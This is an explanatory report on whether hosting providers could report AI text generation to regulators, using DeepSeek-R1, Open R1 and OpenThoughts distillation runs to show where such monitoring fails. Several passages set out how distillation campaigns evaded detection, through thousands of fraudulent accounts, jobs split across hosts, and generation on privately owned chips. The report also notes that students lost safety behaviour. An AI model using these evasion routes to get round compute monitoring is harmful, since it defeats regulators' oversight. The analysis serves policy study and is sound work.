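# Open-weight teacher models and the limits of provider-based reporting of AI generation

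## What provider-based reporting of AI generation is, and which generation has no provider

Provider-based reporting of AI generation is a proposed way of monitoring AI development. Hosting providers, companies that run AI models for customers or rent them the computers to do it, would have to tell a regulator how much their customers generate or compute. The aim is to detect when someone uses text from a strong model to train and improve another model, which requires a great deal of text to do on a serious scale.

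The scheme needs a provider to do the reporting, but some capable models are open-weight, which means that anyone with enough hardware can download their parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) and run them. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A person who runs R1 on their own machines gets the same kind of text as a paying customer of an AI company, but no company is involved in generating it. People disagree about how much this matters, partly because they lump together several quite different ways of running a model.

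### From teacher to student

The training method is distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers to a large set of questions until it can reproduce them. Someone collects prompts, say 100,000 mathematics problems, and has the teacher write one or more solutions to each. A filter removes the solutions with wrong answers, and the rest form a dataset, which is an ordinary text file. The student trains on this file one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and AI companies count and bill text in tokens. At each position, the training program compares the student's prediction with the teacher's token, then adjusts the student's parameters to make that token more probable next time.

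A teacher model computes a probability for every possible next token. A student model can train on all of these probabilities, which carry more information than the generated token alone. Paid services rarely provide the full set, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it directly.

The valuable part of a reasoning model's output is the reasoning trace, the written-out steps that come before the answer, and R1 prints its traces in full. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 (2026) reported a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A student model trained on Claude's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%.

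None of this is improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A regulator might still want the generation counted, because distillation moves the compute-intensive work away from where regulators have tended to look. Rules on AI computing have mostly set thresholds for training runs, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip), but a student can gain a lot from a modest training run if the teacher has already done the compute-intensive part.

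How much distillation helps is less clear. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that distillation brought significant gains in the company's own research, with fewer exchanges than outside labs had collected from Claude. It also states that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student model. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it sells the model those labs were copying. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's earlier accusations, treats the size of the benefit as the main question.

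A treaty body would have a different reason to care about undeclared generation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the task of verifying that all large-scale AI computing follows the rules into two claims: every declared large-scale use follows them, and no undeclared large-scale use exists. Undeclared large-scale generation would make the second claim false, even if every declaration were honest. But the paper uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of chips, a threshold it calls imprecise, and a good deal of useful generation falls below it.

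Counting the volume of generation also has the problem that most of it is ordinary use. Capability-relevant generation, whose output is used to make another model more capable, can look the same. Sometimes the two differ only in how the output is used later. According to Anthropic, one lab bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and put them into its distillation pipeline. Even a provider that counted every token could not have marked those conversations as training data when they took place.

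### What a hosting provider can record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what providers know about their customers. It proposes that companies renting out AI computing act as intermediaries for regulators, as banks do for the authorities that police money laundering. These companies would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers claim, and cut off customers who break the rules. The paper draws on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, before long reasoning traces had become a standard part of training, and its main concern is very large training runs.

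The inventory of records by Heim and colleagues is a good description of what a compute provider can see. Providers hold names, addresses, card details and IP addresses, much of which a customer can fake. They also know which hardware a customer rented and for how many hours, which is very hard to fake because the bill depends on it. They track power draw and network traffic across a cluster, and some track how busy each chip is. Customers' code and data are off limits to providers by design. Heim and colleagues think that better hardware-based privacy tools could one day let a customer prove facts about a job without showing its contents, but those tools were not ready for production use.

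A provider might be able to work out from such records what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which classifiers used chip-level measurements to distinguish ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. The experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and Heim and colleagues concede that a 5% error rate may be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. They still judge that providers could probably recognise large-scale inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. It is harder to tell whether that inference serves a chatbot or produces training data, and the experiment did not test this.

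A duty to report generation volume would go further than what Heim and colleagues propose. For many purposes, they would have the provider keep its records and hand them over only on a legal demand, with automatic reports for special cases such as very large training runs.

Probably no government today requires providers to report how much their models generate. The closest rules cover other information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, asked for reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters, but not on the running of finished models. A proposed rule under the same order would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. EU law requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use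 and data traffic. A regulator could guess the size of a site from these figures, but not its output in tokens. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the US executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October 2026. The bills in Congress that Zhou describes deal with which Chinese models the government may buy or use.

### Who could report what

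A provider can see the most when it owns a model and sells access to it. Anthropic can count the tokens that each Claude account generates and read the prompts, which a company that only rents out computers cannot do. Heim and colleagues left such services outside their scope, though they thought similar duties could work there. Anthropic's reports from 2026 give a good idea of what a provider notices when it looks.

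In February Anthropic announced that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It identified them from patterns across requests rather than from any single prompt. These patterns included huge volume on a few narrow skills, repeated prompt structures, synchronized traffic across accounts, shared payment methods, and metadata that in some cases led to named researchers. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven labs. The largest campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

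Anthropic responded with classifiers that look for extraction, identity checks on suspicious accounts, and bans. It also shared technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies. To make Claude's output less useful for distillation, it now gives customers the raw reasoning only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that stops customers of the newest models from tampering with a conversation to extract the reasoning. The check also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 percent. A company can only measure the harvesting it detects, so the true fall may be smaller.

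The campaigns' sixteen million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. A reporting rule with a threshold per customer would have recorded the campaigns as thousands of small customers or, more likely, not at all. Linking the accounts took an investigation, which Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to carry out.

Companies that serve another developer's open weights have little reason of their own to report distillation. Many firms download DeepSeek's R1, run it in a data centre and sell access by the token. Like Anthropic with its own models, they can see prompts and outputs, and they already count tokens for billing. DeepSeek sees none of this. But a customer who distils R1 through such a host copies nothing the host owns, and DeepSeek's licence allows it, so the law would have to require hosts to report. Since every host offers the same weights,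 a customer can also split a large job among several of them, and somebody would need to add up the reports.

Still, these hosts matter a lot to the size of the gap, because "open" describes the weights and the published dataset, and an open teacher may have run on a provider's machines. When Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and datasets, introduced its own R1 dataset, it remarked that the community had been distilling the model "from inference providers" and presented its own run on 512 chips as a departure. Hugging Face gave no count, but it was well placed to know. Some of the work did not use an open teacher at all. Interconnects recalls that very prominent early reasoning research built on Gemini, Google's closed model. So for much of what people call open reasoning data, some company had a billing record of the tokens, and a reporting duty could have covered their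 generation.

Rented machines are harder. Here the customer hires bare computers, loads the weights and runs the model without help. The owner of the machines sees GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) and can turn them into a ceiling on computing, a method that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting:

FLOP available = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds rented

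A thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. At 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that allows about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. To convert that to tokens, the chips' owner needs to know the size of the model, because a model uses roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so the ceiling is 1.2 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion for a model a tenth of that size. Actual output would be far below either figure, since chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. The customer may instead have spent the day training a model and generated no text worth keeping. The owner could honestly report 24,000 GPU-hours in every one of these cases, and a regulator would learn little beyond who rented a lot of computing.

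The owner of the chips may not flag the job. To spare ordinary customers, Heim and colleagues proposed looking only at those with enough hardware for frontier work, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips. A customer who generates training data can use far fewer, and can spread the job over weeks or across chips from several owners, because chips working on different problems don't need to exchange data. A single large training run is much harder to split up this way.

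The last case is self-hosted generation in the strict sense, where the user runs the model on their own hardware and no hosting provider serves it. Only the user knows exactly how many tokens the model generated. Heim and colleagues wanted the largest owners who keep their computing to themselves to follow the same rules as everyone else, so that a technology company could not escape them by calling its usage internal. But they recognized that when the provider and the AI developer are one firm, or close partners, both gain from a false report, so they suggested outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

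Smaller owners leave only indirect records. The firm that sold the chips has an invoice, and the electricity company has a meter reading. If the machines are in a shared data centre, its operator knows how much power they draw. These records would look much the same if the owner were rendering films. The only clear evidence of AI generation is the dataset itself, which anyone can download and count if its makers publish it.

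## OpenR1-Math-220k: a reasoning dataset made on 512 privately run GPUs

In February 2025 Hugging Face published OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset it generated by running DeepSeek-R1 on its own cluster, without a hosting provider. The company described the run in enough detail for an outsider to estimate how many tokens R1 generated and how much hardware that took.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

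DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. DeepSeek (2025) summed up the terms as "Distill & commercialize freely!" and also allowed customers of its paid service to train other models on its output. The formal wording, in Hugging Face's copy of the model card (*DeepSeek R1*), permits "distillation for training other LLMs" and contains no request for users to tell DeepSeek what they are doing.

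The release included the weights of R1 and its sibling model R1-Zero, six small distilled models, and code for running them. It left out the training code, the data, and the verifiers (the programs that check answers during training), according to *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models* (Tunstall, 2025). So anyone with the hardware could run the teacher, but nobody outside DeepSeek could repeat its training. A journal published a paper on R1 that September, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) noted that it still did not include the training data. In one public version of the paper, the sentence announcing the data's release has "xxx" in place of an address.

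The missing data included the samples used to train the six small models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 804,745 of them. About 600,000 are reasoning problems, and the rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek made the reasoning samples by having a half-finished version of R1 answer each question several times and keeping only the correct answers. For some questions that simple rules could not check, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared R1's answer with a reference. The samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

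According to the later, longer version of the paper, DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating the data, or $10,000 at its assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Training R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000 GPU-hours, so the data accounted for about 3% of the total cost, excluding V3, the base model for both.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model needs a teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. After more than 10,000 steps, the model solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students. The same base model scored 72.6% when trained on the 800,000 samples instead. On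 LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%, respectively.

Reinforcement learning also required generating text. Each step used 512 answers, so the model without a teacher wrote more than five million of them, several times the number of samples that the distilled model trained on. The comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the work of making the teacher, but someone who downloads R1 doesn't have to do that work. Guo and colleagues caution that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

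### How Hugging Face made its own traces

Hugging Face began its Open R1 project about a week after R1's release to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had withheld, starting with the distillation data.

R1 is too large for a standard server with eight H100 chips. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and the server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from the project's first week, describes an attempt on two such servers. The model fitted, but it could work on only eight problems at a time, because a model also needs memory for every token of every answer in progress. When the memory filled up, some answers had to wait and start again later. Four servers, with 32 chips, had room for 32 problems at a time. The team had also been sending problems in batches of 500, which left the chips partly idle while the slowest answers in a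 batch finished. The team fixed this by sending a new problem whenever an answer came back.

The full run used 512 H100s, enough for 16 of these 32-chip groups. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) reports that R1 answered 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. R1 answered most of them twice and some four times, for about 800,000 traces in all. Hugging Face cut answers off at 16,000 tokens, after finding that 8,000 were enough for only 75% of the problems and that most of the others needed the full 16,000.

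A program called Math-Verify then compared each final answer with the reference. R1 had produced at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems, which gives the 220,000 in the dataset's name. Some problems failed the check because the reference was missing or in a format that the program couldn't read. Hugging Face therefore used a second model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to judge a subset of the rejected problems, and this recovered 28,000 of them. A reader asked in the post's comments why the total wasn't 248,000. A co-author replied that the second model had checked only one of the dataset's two parts, which doesn't fully explain the number.

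Much of the output was of little use. The dataset has a default part of 94,000 problems and an extension of 131,000, and models trained on the extension did worse, probably because many of its questions are easier. Hugging Face also tried using a third model to pick the best of several correct answers, but this worked no better than picking one at random. It trained its student on the default part alone, which contains less than a quarter of the problems that R1 attempted. Under a duty to report tokens, all 800,000 traces would have counted, although the student never trained on most of them.

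### GPU-hours, tokens and FLOP

Hugging Face gives its speed in answers per hour per H100. Another reader asked how it could measure this when R1 doesn't fit on one chip, and the answer was that the team had divided the output of 32 chips by 32. The serving program it began with, vLLM, managed 15 answers per GPU-hour. Another program, SGLang, managed 25. Hugging Face doesn't give the share of the traces that came from each, so the cost of the run is a range:

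| | At 15 answers per GPU-hour | At 25 answers per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per day on 512 chips | 184,320 | 307,200 |
| GPU-hours for 800,000 answers | 53,333 | 32,000 |
| Days on 512 chips | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Rent at $2 per GPU-hour | $107,000 | $64,000 |

The daily figures fit the 180,000 and 300,000 that Hugging Face reports, and the number of days fits its "just a few days". Even at the faster speed, the run took more than six times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek had used for a dataset of similar size. At the slower speed, it took more than the 41,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for the final training of R1.

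Estimating the number of tokens takes an assumption about length. Hugging Face found that R1's answers in another dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, averaged about 6,000 tokens, and the mathematics samples in DeepSeek's own data averaged 6,094. With 6,000 tokens per answer:

800,000 answers × 6,000 tokens = 4.8 billion tokens

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because DeepSeek's average covers only the answers it kept, and R1 writes more when a problem is hard. The cut-off of 16,000 tokens per answer limits the total to 12.8 billion tokens.

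At two FLOP per active parameter per token, R1's computing comes to:

2 × 37 billion × 4.8 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP

This leaves out the compute used to read the questions and look back over earlier text, which is fairly small for answers of this length. The total is about 280,000 times smaller than the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order and about 28,000 times smaller than the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU AI Act. The Act can count this kind of generation towards the model trained on it.

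At 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could have done between 1.2 and 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 32,000 to 53,333 GPU-hours, so Hugging Face used only 0.2% to 0.3% of the peak. Usage was this low because the chips have to read parameters from memory for every token. A busy server spreads that reading over hundreds of answers at once, while Hugging Face's setup spread it over only 32. Each chip produced roughly 25 to 42 tokens per second. DeepSeek's figures work out at about 240 per chip, counting only the tokens it kept. The developers of vLLM have since reported 2,200 on the newer H200 chip.

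This makes GPU-hours a poor guide to output. Applying compute accounting to this run, assuming peak speed and a model of R1's size, would give an upper bound of 1.6 to 2.6 trillion tokens, more than 300 times what R1 probably generated.

Training the student took much less compute than generating the data. Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three passes through the default data, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. If each problem contributed one trace of 6,000 tokens, training took about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, a fifth of what generation took. The difference in GPU-hours is much larger, because training keeps chips busier. At 30% of peak speed, which is fairly ordinary for training, the run would take about 70 GPU-hours, or twice that with two traces per problem. A regulator who watched only the training run would have missed more than 99% of the GPU-hours.

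### How good the student was

The student, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, started from a mathematics model in Alibaba's Qwen series. Hugging Face compared it with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size and with OpenThinker-7B, a student from the OpenThoughts project. The scores are percentages. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 91.6 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
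| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | 90.6 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 89.6 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

Hugging Face announced that its student model matched DeepSeek's. That is fair for two of the three tests, but less clear for AIME 2024, where the gap was 6.6 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so that gap amounts to two problems.

A commenter also objected that DeepSeek's paper reports higher scores for its 7B model than Hugging Face's table does. The paper gives 92.8 on MATH-500 and 55.5 on AIME 2024, while the table gives 91.6 and 43.3. If DeepSeek's numbers are right, the new student model was nearly 19 points behind DeepSeek's on AIME 2024 instead of seven.

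The likely explanation is chance. Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, as it would if each model had tried each problem once. For a model that solves about half of the problems, luck can move such a score by several points. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the project's code repository, reports a more careful measurement with 64 attempts per problem. DeepSeek's model scores 50.8 there, much closer to DeepSeek's figure than the 43.3 in the table. Hugging Face attributes the remaining difference to the number of attempts, which DeepSeek did not specify for each test. When Hugging Face retested the other five distilled models on AIME 2024, the smallest scored slightly higher than in DeepSeek's paper, and the other four scored about three to seven points lower.

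So DeepSeek's numbers may be somewhat high, but the announcement had little evidence for its claim that the student matched its rival. As another commenter pointed out, the post also omits the Qwen model's score before training, so it doesn't show how much the traces helped. As a rough guide, Guo and colleagues measured 7.9% on AIME 2024 for an older Qwen mathematics model of the same size.

Better evidence came in May 2025, when Hugging Face released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked R1 traces in mathematics, programming and science. A student model trained on it, from the same base as DeepSeek's 7B model, scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's. It also scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench and on a test of graduate-level science, but lower on MATH-500 (89.0 against 93.5). An outside group had therefore replaced DeepSeek's withheld dataset for most practical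 purposes, using fewer than half as many samples.

Two months earlier the project had released CodeForces-CoTs, with 100,000 R1 solutions to 10,000 programming contest problems. Hugging Face reports that a 32B student trained on these solutions beat R1 on IOI24, a benchmark of very hard olympiad problems. This is only one benchmark in a narrow field, and Hugging Face put it together. The student probably did well because it specialized in contest programming, while R1 has to handle many kinds of task. Still, the result shows that a student can outperform its teacher in at least one field, so a regulator can't treat the strength of the open teacher as a firm upper limit on the strength of its students.

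### If Hugging Face had published nothing

If Hugging Face had not published the dataset and blog posts, DeepSeek would have had no record of the run. DeepSeek would have had a record if Hugging Face had bought the traces from it instead. The 4.8 billion output tokens would have cost about $10,500 at DeepSeek's launch price of $2.19 per million. Running the model privately, at rental prices, cost six to ten times as much. In early 2025, then, a buyer with no chips and no need for secrecy had good reason to use a provider, which could have been required to report the job. Hugging Face's calculation was different because it already had the chips.

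Download records would not have helped much. Tunstall counted 9.1 million downloads of DeepSeek's eight R1 models in one month of spring 2025, but a download doesn't show whether anyone ran the model or for what purpose. He also counted more than a thousand reasoning datasets published by then, and anyone can train on those without generating any tokens themselves.

Outsiders could have used press coverage to roughly estimate how much the project could generate. TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) reported that the company planned to use its research cluster of 768 H100s to replicate R1 within a few weeks. At 25 answers per GPU-hour, the whole cluster could have produced about 460,000 answers a day, though this is an estimate of capacity, not actual output. TechCrunch also learned of the plan by interviewing people on the project, and a group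 that wanted to keep its generation quiet would not have given the interview.

If Hugging Face rented the GPUs, a hosting provider might have had something to report. Hugging Face calls the machines "our science cluster" and describes the generation as local, which would be true of chips it owned or held on a long lease. But under a year-round lease, the bill for a week of generation would have looked like any other week's. The job was also small, at 512 GPUs, by the standards of those who want to monitor computing. Heim and colleagues had in mind customers with tens of thousands of chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts at thousands of chips.

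If Hugging Face had released the student model without the data, the model would have been a better clue. Long, R1-style reasoning from a 7B model suggests a reasoning teacher, but it doesn't show how much text the teacher wrote or whose machines it ran on. Outsiders have struggled to settle this kind of question even for R1, although its weights are public and thousands of people have examined it. In January 2025, media reports said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which they say came in with ordinary web pages.

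DeepSeek's 800,000 samples are the closest real example of an unreleased dataset. DeepSeek disclosed their approximate number in January 2025. It chose to add the GPU-hours and average lengths only in a later version of its paper, and nobody outside the company can check them.

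## OpenThoughts: which open teachers work, and how much data they need to produce

R1 is hard to use as a teacher without a cluster, since Hugging Face needed groups of 32 chips to run it at a reasonable speed. The OpenThoughts project later got better results from a teacher about a twentieth of the size. In this project, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, the company Bespoke Labs and more than a dozen other institutions publish open datasets for training reasoning models. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on what makes such a dataset effective.

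To see whether it could do without a teacher, the team also searched a large web crawl for text resembling R1's long reasoning traces. Even the closest matches looked quite different. The one Guha and colleagues print is a page of worked answers to an algebra textbook. So in 2025, anyone who wanted this kind of data in bulk had to generate it or take it from someone who had generated it.

### A thousand experiments on one small student

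In each trial, the team built a dataset of 31,600 examples, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and scored the student on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. That size, halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, kept the trials affordable but still informative. The team held back four more tests, including AIME 2025, until the experiments were over, to check whether the recipe worked on tests it had not been tuned for.

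The pipeline has six steps: find sources of questions, mix them, filter the questions, decide how many answers to collect for each, filter the answers, and choose a teacher. The team varied one step at a time and usually kept the version with the best average score before moving on. This takes fewer experiments than testing every combination, but it can miss good ones. For example, the team chose its questions using R1's answers and tried other teachers only at the end.

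The choice of questions had a large effect on the student's score. With R1 answering 31,600 questions each time, students averaged 38.8% with the best source of programming questions and 21.6% with the worst. Mixing in more sources usually lowered the score.

Collecting 16 answers per question also worked, mainly because it made the dataset 16 times as large without requiring new questions. When the team kept the number of examples fixed, 16 answers to each of a few questions did about as well as one answer to each of many, though one answer per question was slightly better for mathematics. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples but only about 75,000 different questions, so a shortage of questions need not prevent a developer from building a large dataset.

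Filtering out wrong answers, which Hugging Face had put much effort into, did not clearly help. In mathematics, students did no better with checked answers than with a random selection of the same size. In programming, the best filter beat random selection by 2.5 points, but training on all the answers, with twice as many examples, did as well as the best filter. This may not hold for larger students. The team went back to its first large dataset and found that checking the answers had lowered a 7B student's average by three points but raised a 32B student's by more than two.

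For the last step, the team compared R1 with two smaller open-weight models: Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion parameters. These are the students' averages on the eight tests:

| Questions | Taught by QwQ-32B | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 44.2 | 41.6 | 30.6 |
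| Science | 39.1 | 35.9 | 21.7 |

Phi did poorly partly because it often leaves out the tags that the testing program uses to find code. QwQ's win looks more reliable. Guha and colleagues describe it as a weaker teacher beating a stronger one, but I would put it less strongly.

R1 scores about three points higher than QwQ itself on average across the eight tests, but almost all of that lead comes from JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exam. QwQ matches or beats R1 on all three mathematics tests and is well ahead on LiveCodeBench.

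The team then had QwQ write the answers for the full dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, 15.3 points above DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and 45 points above the Qwen model it was trained from. The team had included no safety data, and the student also became less safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its share of fully harmful responses rose from 14.5% before training to 55.5% after it.

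### Where the teachers ran

OpenThoughts used a mixture of paid services, academic machines and other people's data:

| Work | Model | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the trial datasets | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's paid service |
| Writing, rating and screening questions | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | Paid access to OpenAI's closed models |
| The final 1.2 million answers | QwQ-32B | 16 single-chip machines, probably at a university |
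| About 600,000 examples in the second release | DeepSeek-R1 | Hugging Face's cluster, for Open R1 |

The project's account of its computing starts with the third release, so it doesn't cover the R1 answers the team collected for the earlier releases.

Each trial dataset cost about $300 to generate at DeepSeek. At the launch price, that would buy 137 million tokens, or about 4,300 per answer. DeepSeek could have reported this generation, but only a law that binds a company in China could have required it to.

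Generating the final answers took 22,000 GPU-hours on 16 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. That is about eight weeks if all 16 ran without a break, or $44,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Guha and colleagues don't name the site, but it was probably Vista, a GH200 cluster at the University of Texas that they thank in their acknowledgements. The operators of a university computing centre know how many GPU-hours each project uses, so they could see this run. But such centres typically grant time to researchers instead of selling it, so a law written for commercial providers might not cover them.

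Traces in a sample of the dataset averaged 11,600 tokens, which suggests a total of about 14 billion tokens. Each chip therefore produced around 175 tokens per second, at least four times the speed of Hugging Face's R1 run. QwQ's parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the whole model fits on one of these chips.

Generation also used a smaller share of the compute than it had for Hugging Face. Training OpenThinker3-7B took 25,000 GPU-hours on older A100 chips. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, five passes over the data come to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as generating the data with QwQ. A regulator who watched only the training run would have missed about half of the GPU-hours, compared with more than 99% for Open R1.

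To find hard questions in mathematics and science, the OpenThoughts team had GPT-4.1-mini answer each candidate and kept the questions with the longest answers. The team filtered about three million mathematics questions this way. If OpenAI had been required to report what its models generated, its report would have included millions of short answers that the team used only for their length, and none of the 1.2 million answers that trained the student model.

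The questions also came from several sources. For the second release, GPT-4o-mini turned passages of mathematical text into questions. For the third, it extracted chemistry questions from textbooks and rewrote them. Other questions came from public forums or from datasets that other language models had written.

Open R1's traces make up more than half of the second release, so the OpenThoughts team got most of a million-example dataset without running a teacher. Others then built on OpenThoughts. In 2025, the AM team at the Chinese property company Beike published a dataset of 1.4 million examples whose sources included OpenThoughts and Open R1. The team had R1 write 900,000 of the answers and took the other 500,000 from open datasets (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*). The team warns that its record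 of sources may contain errors, because some of the datasets contain parts of others.

### Other teachers and newer students

*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also from the AM team, reports a larger comparison of teachers. The team had three open-weight models answer the same 1.89 million questions, retrying each question until an answer passed an automatic check. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each model's answers. On AIME 2025, the copy trained on R1's answers scored 52.8%, the one trained on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 62.2%, and the one trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers scored 72.2%.

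AM-Thinking-v1 is the team's own model, so its result warrants some caution. It was also built from Qwen2.5-32B, the student model, and a student may learn more easily from a related model. This could also apply to OpenThoughts, where QwQ and the student both came from the Qwen2.5 family. Still, both teams found a 32-billion-parameter model that was a better teacher than R1.

Closed models had no clear advantage as teachers either. Guha and colleagues compared three versions of s1K, a set of 1,000 hard questions originally paired with answers from Google's Gemini. The student trained on R1's answers scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 59.6% for Gemini's answers and 51.5% for Claude 3.7's. These models date from early 2025, so the result doesn't show that open teachers match the closed models of late 2026.

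Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the best check with newer students in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had 11 open-weight teachers answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's answers, repeating the whole process three times. The scores below are for four of the teachers, averaged over four mathematics tests. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

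| Student | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 15.2 |
| *Teacher's own score* | 91.1 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 88.3 |

QwQ's advantage over R1 holds for the smaller Qwen students, including the newer Qwen3-4B. It disappears for Qwen3-14B and for Meta's Llama, which fits the idea that it helps if teacher and student come from the same model family. More strikingly, a teacher with 4 billion parameters did about as well as R1 or better with every student. Its parameters take up about 8 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a gaming PC. GPT-OSS-120B scores higher than QwQ on the tests but was a much worse teacher.

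Yang and colleagues propose a way to predict which teacher will suit a student. For each token in a trace, they compute its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives it) and its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens. They then divide one total by the other:

rank-surprisal ratio = sum of ranks ÷ sum of surprisals

A low ratio means that the student would seldom write these tokens itself but already ranks them near the top of its options for the next token. Across the five students, the correlation between the ratio and the scores after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Calculating the ratio takes only a small sample from each teacher, so someone with little hardware could find a good teacher without running a thousand experiments.

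Other work also found that a stronger teacher isn't always better, though in different kinds of training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, found that the company's Small model taught better than its stronger Medium model during pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from general text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers could improve stronger students at that stage. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers scored nearly the same, but the student trained by the one with shorter answers scored two points lower.

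A reporting scheme therefore can't rely much on the teacher being large. A rule that applied only to the clusters needed to run R1 would have missed QwQ running on 16 separate chips, and one chip would have been enough to generate a smaller dataset.

### Does more data mean a better student?

A duty to report tokens assumes that token counts indicate how much a student could gain. The AM team's experiment tests this well because every teacher answered the same questions. R1's answers averaged 3,785 tokens and AM-Thinking-v1's averaged 3,757, so each dataset held about 7 billion tokens. The students trained on them scored 19 points apart on AIME 2025. These totals leave out failed attempts, which Tian and colleagues don't count, but a token count of the finished datasets would have shown almost no difference.

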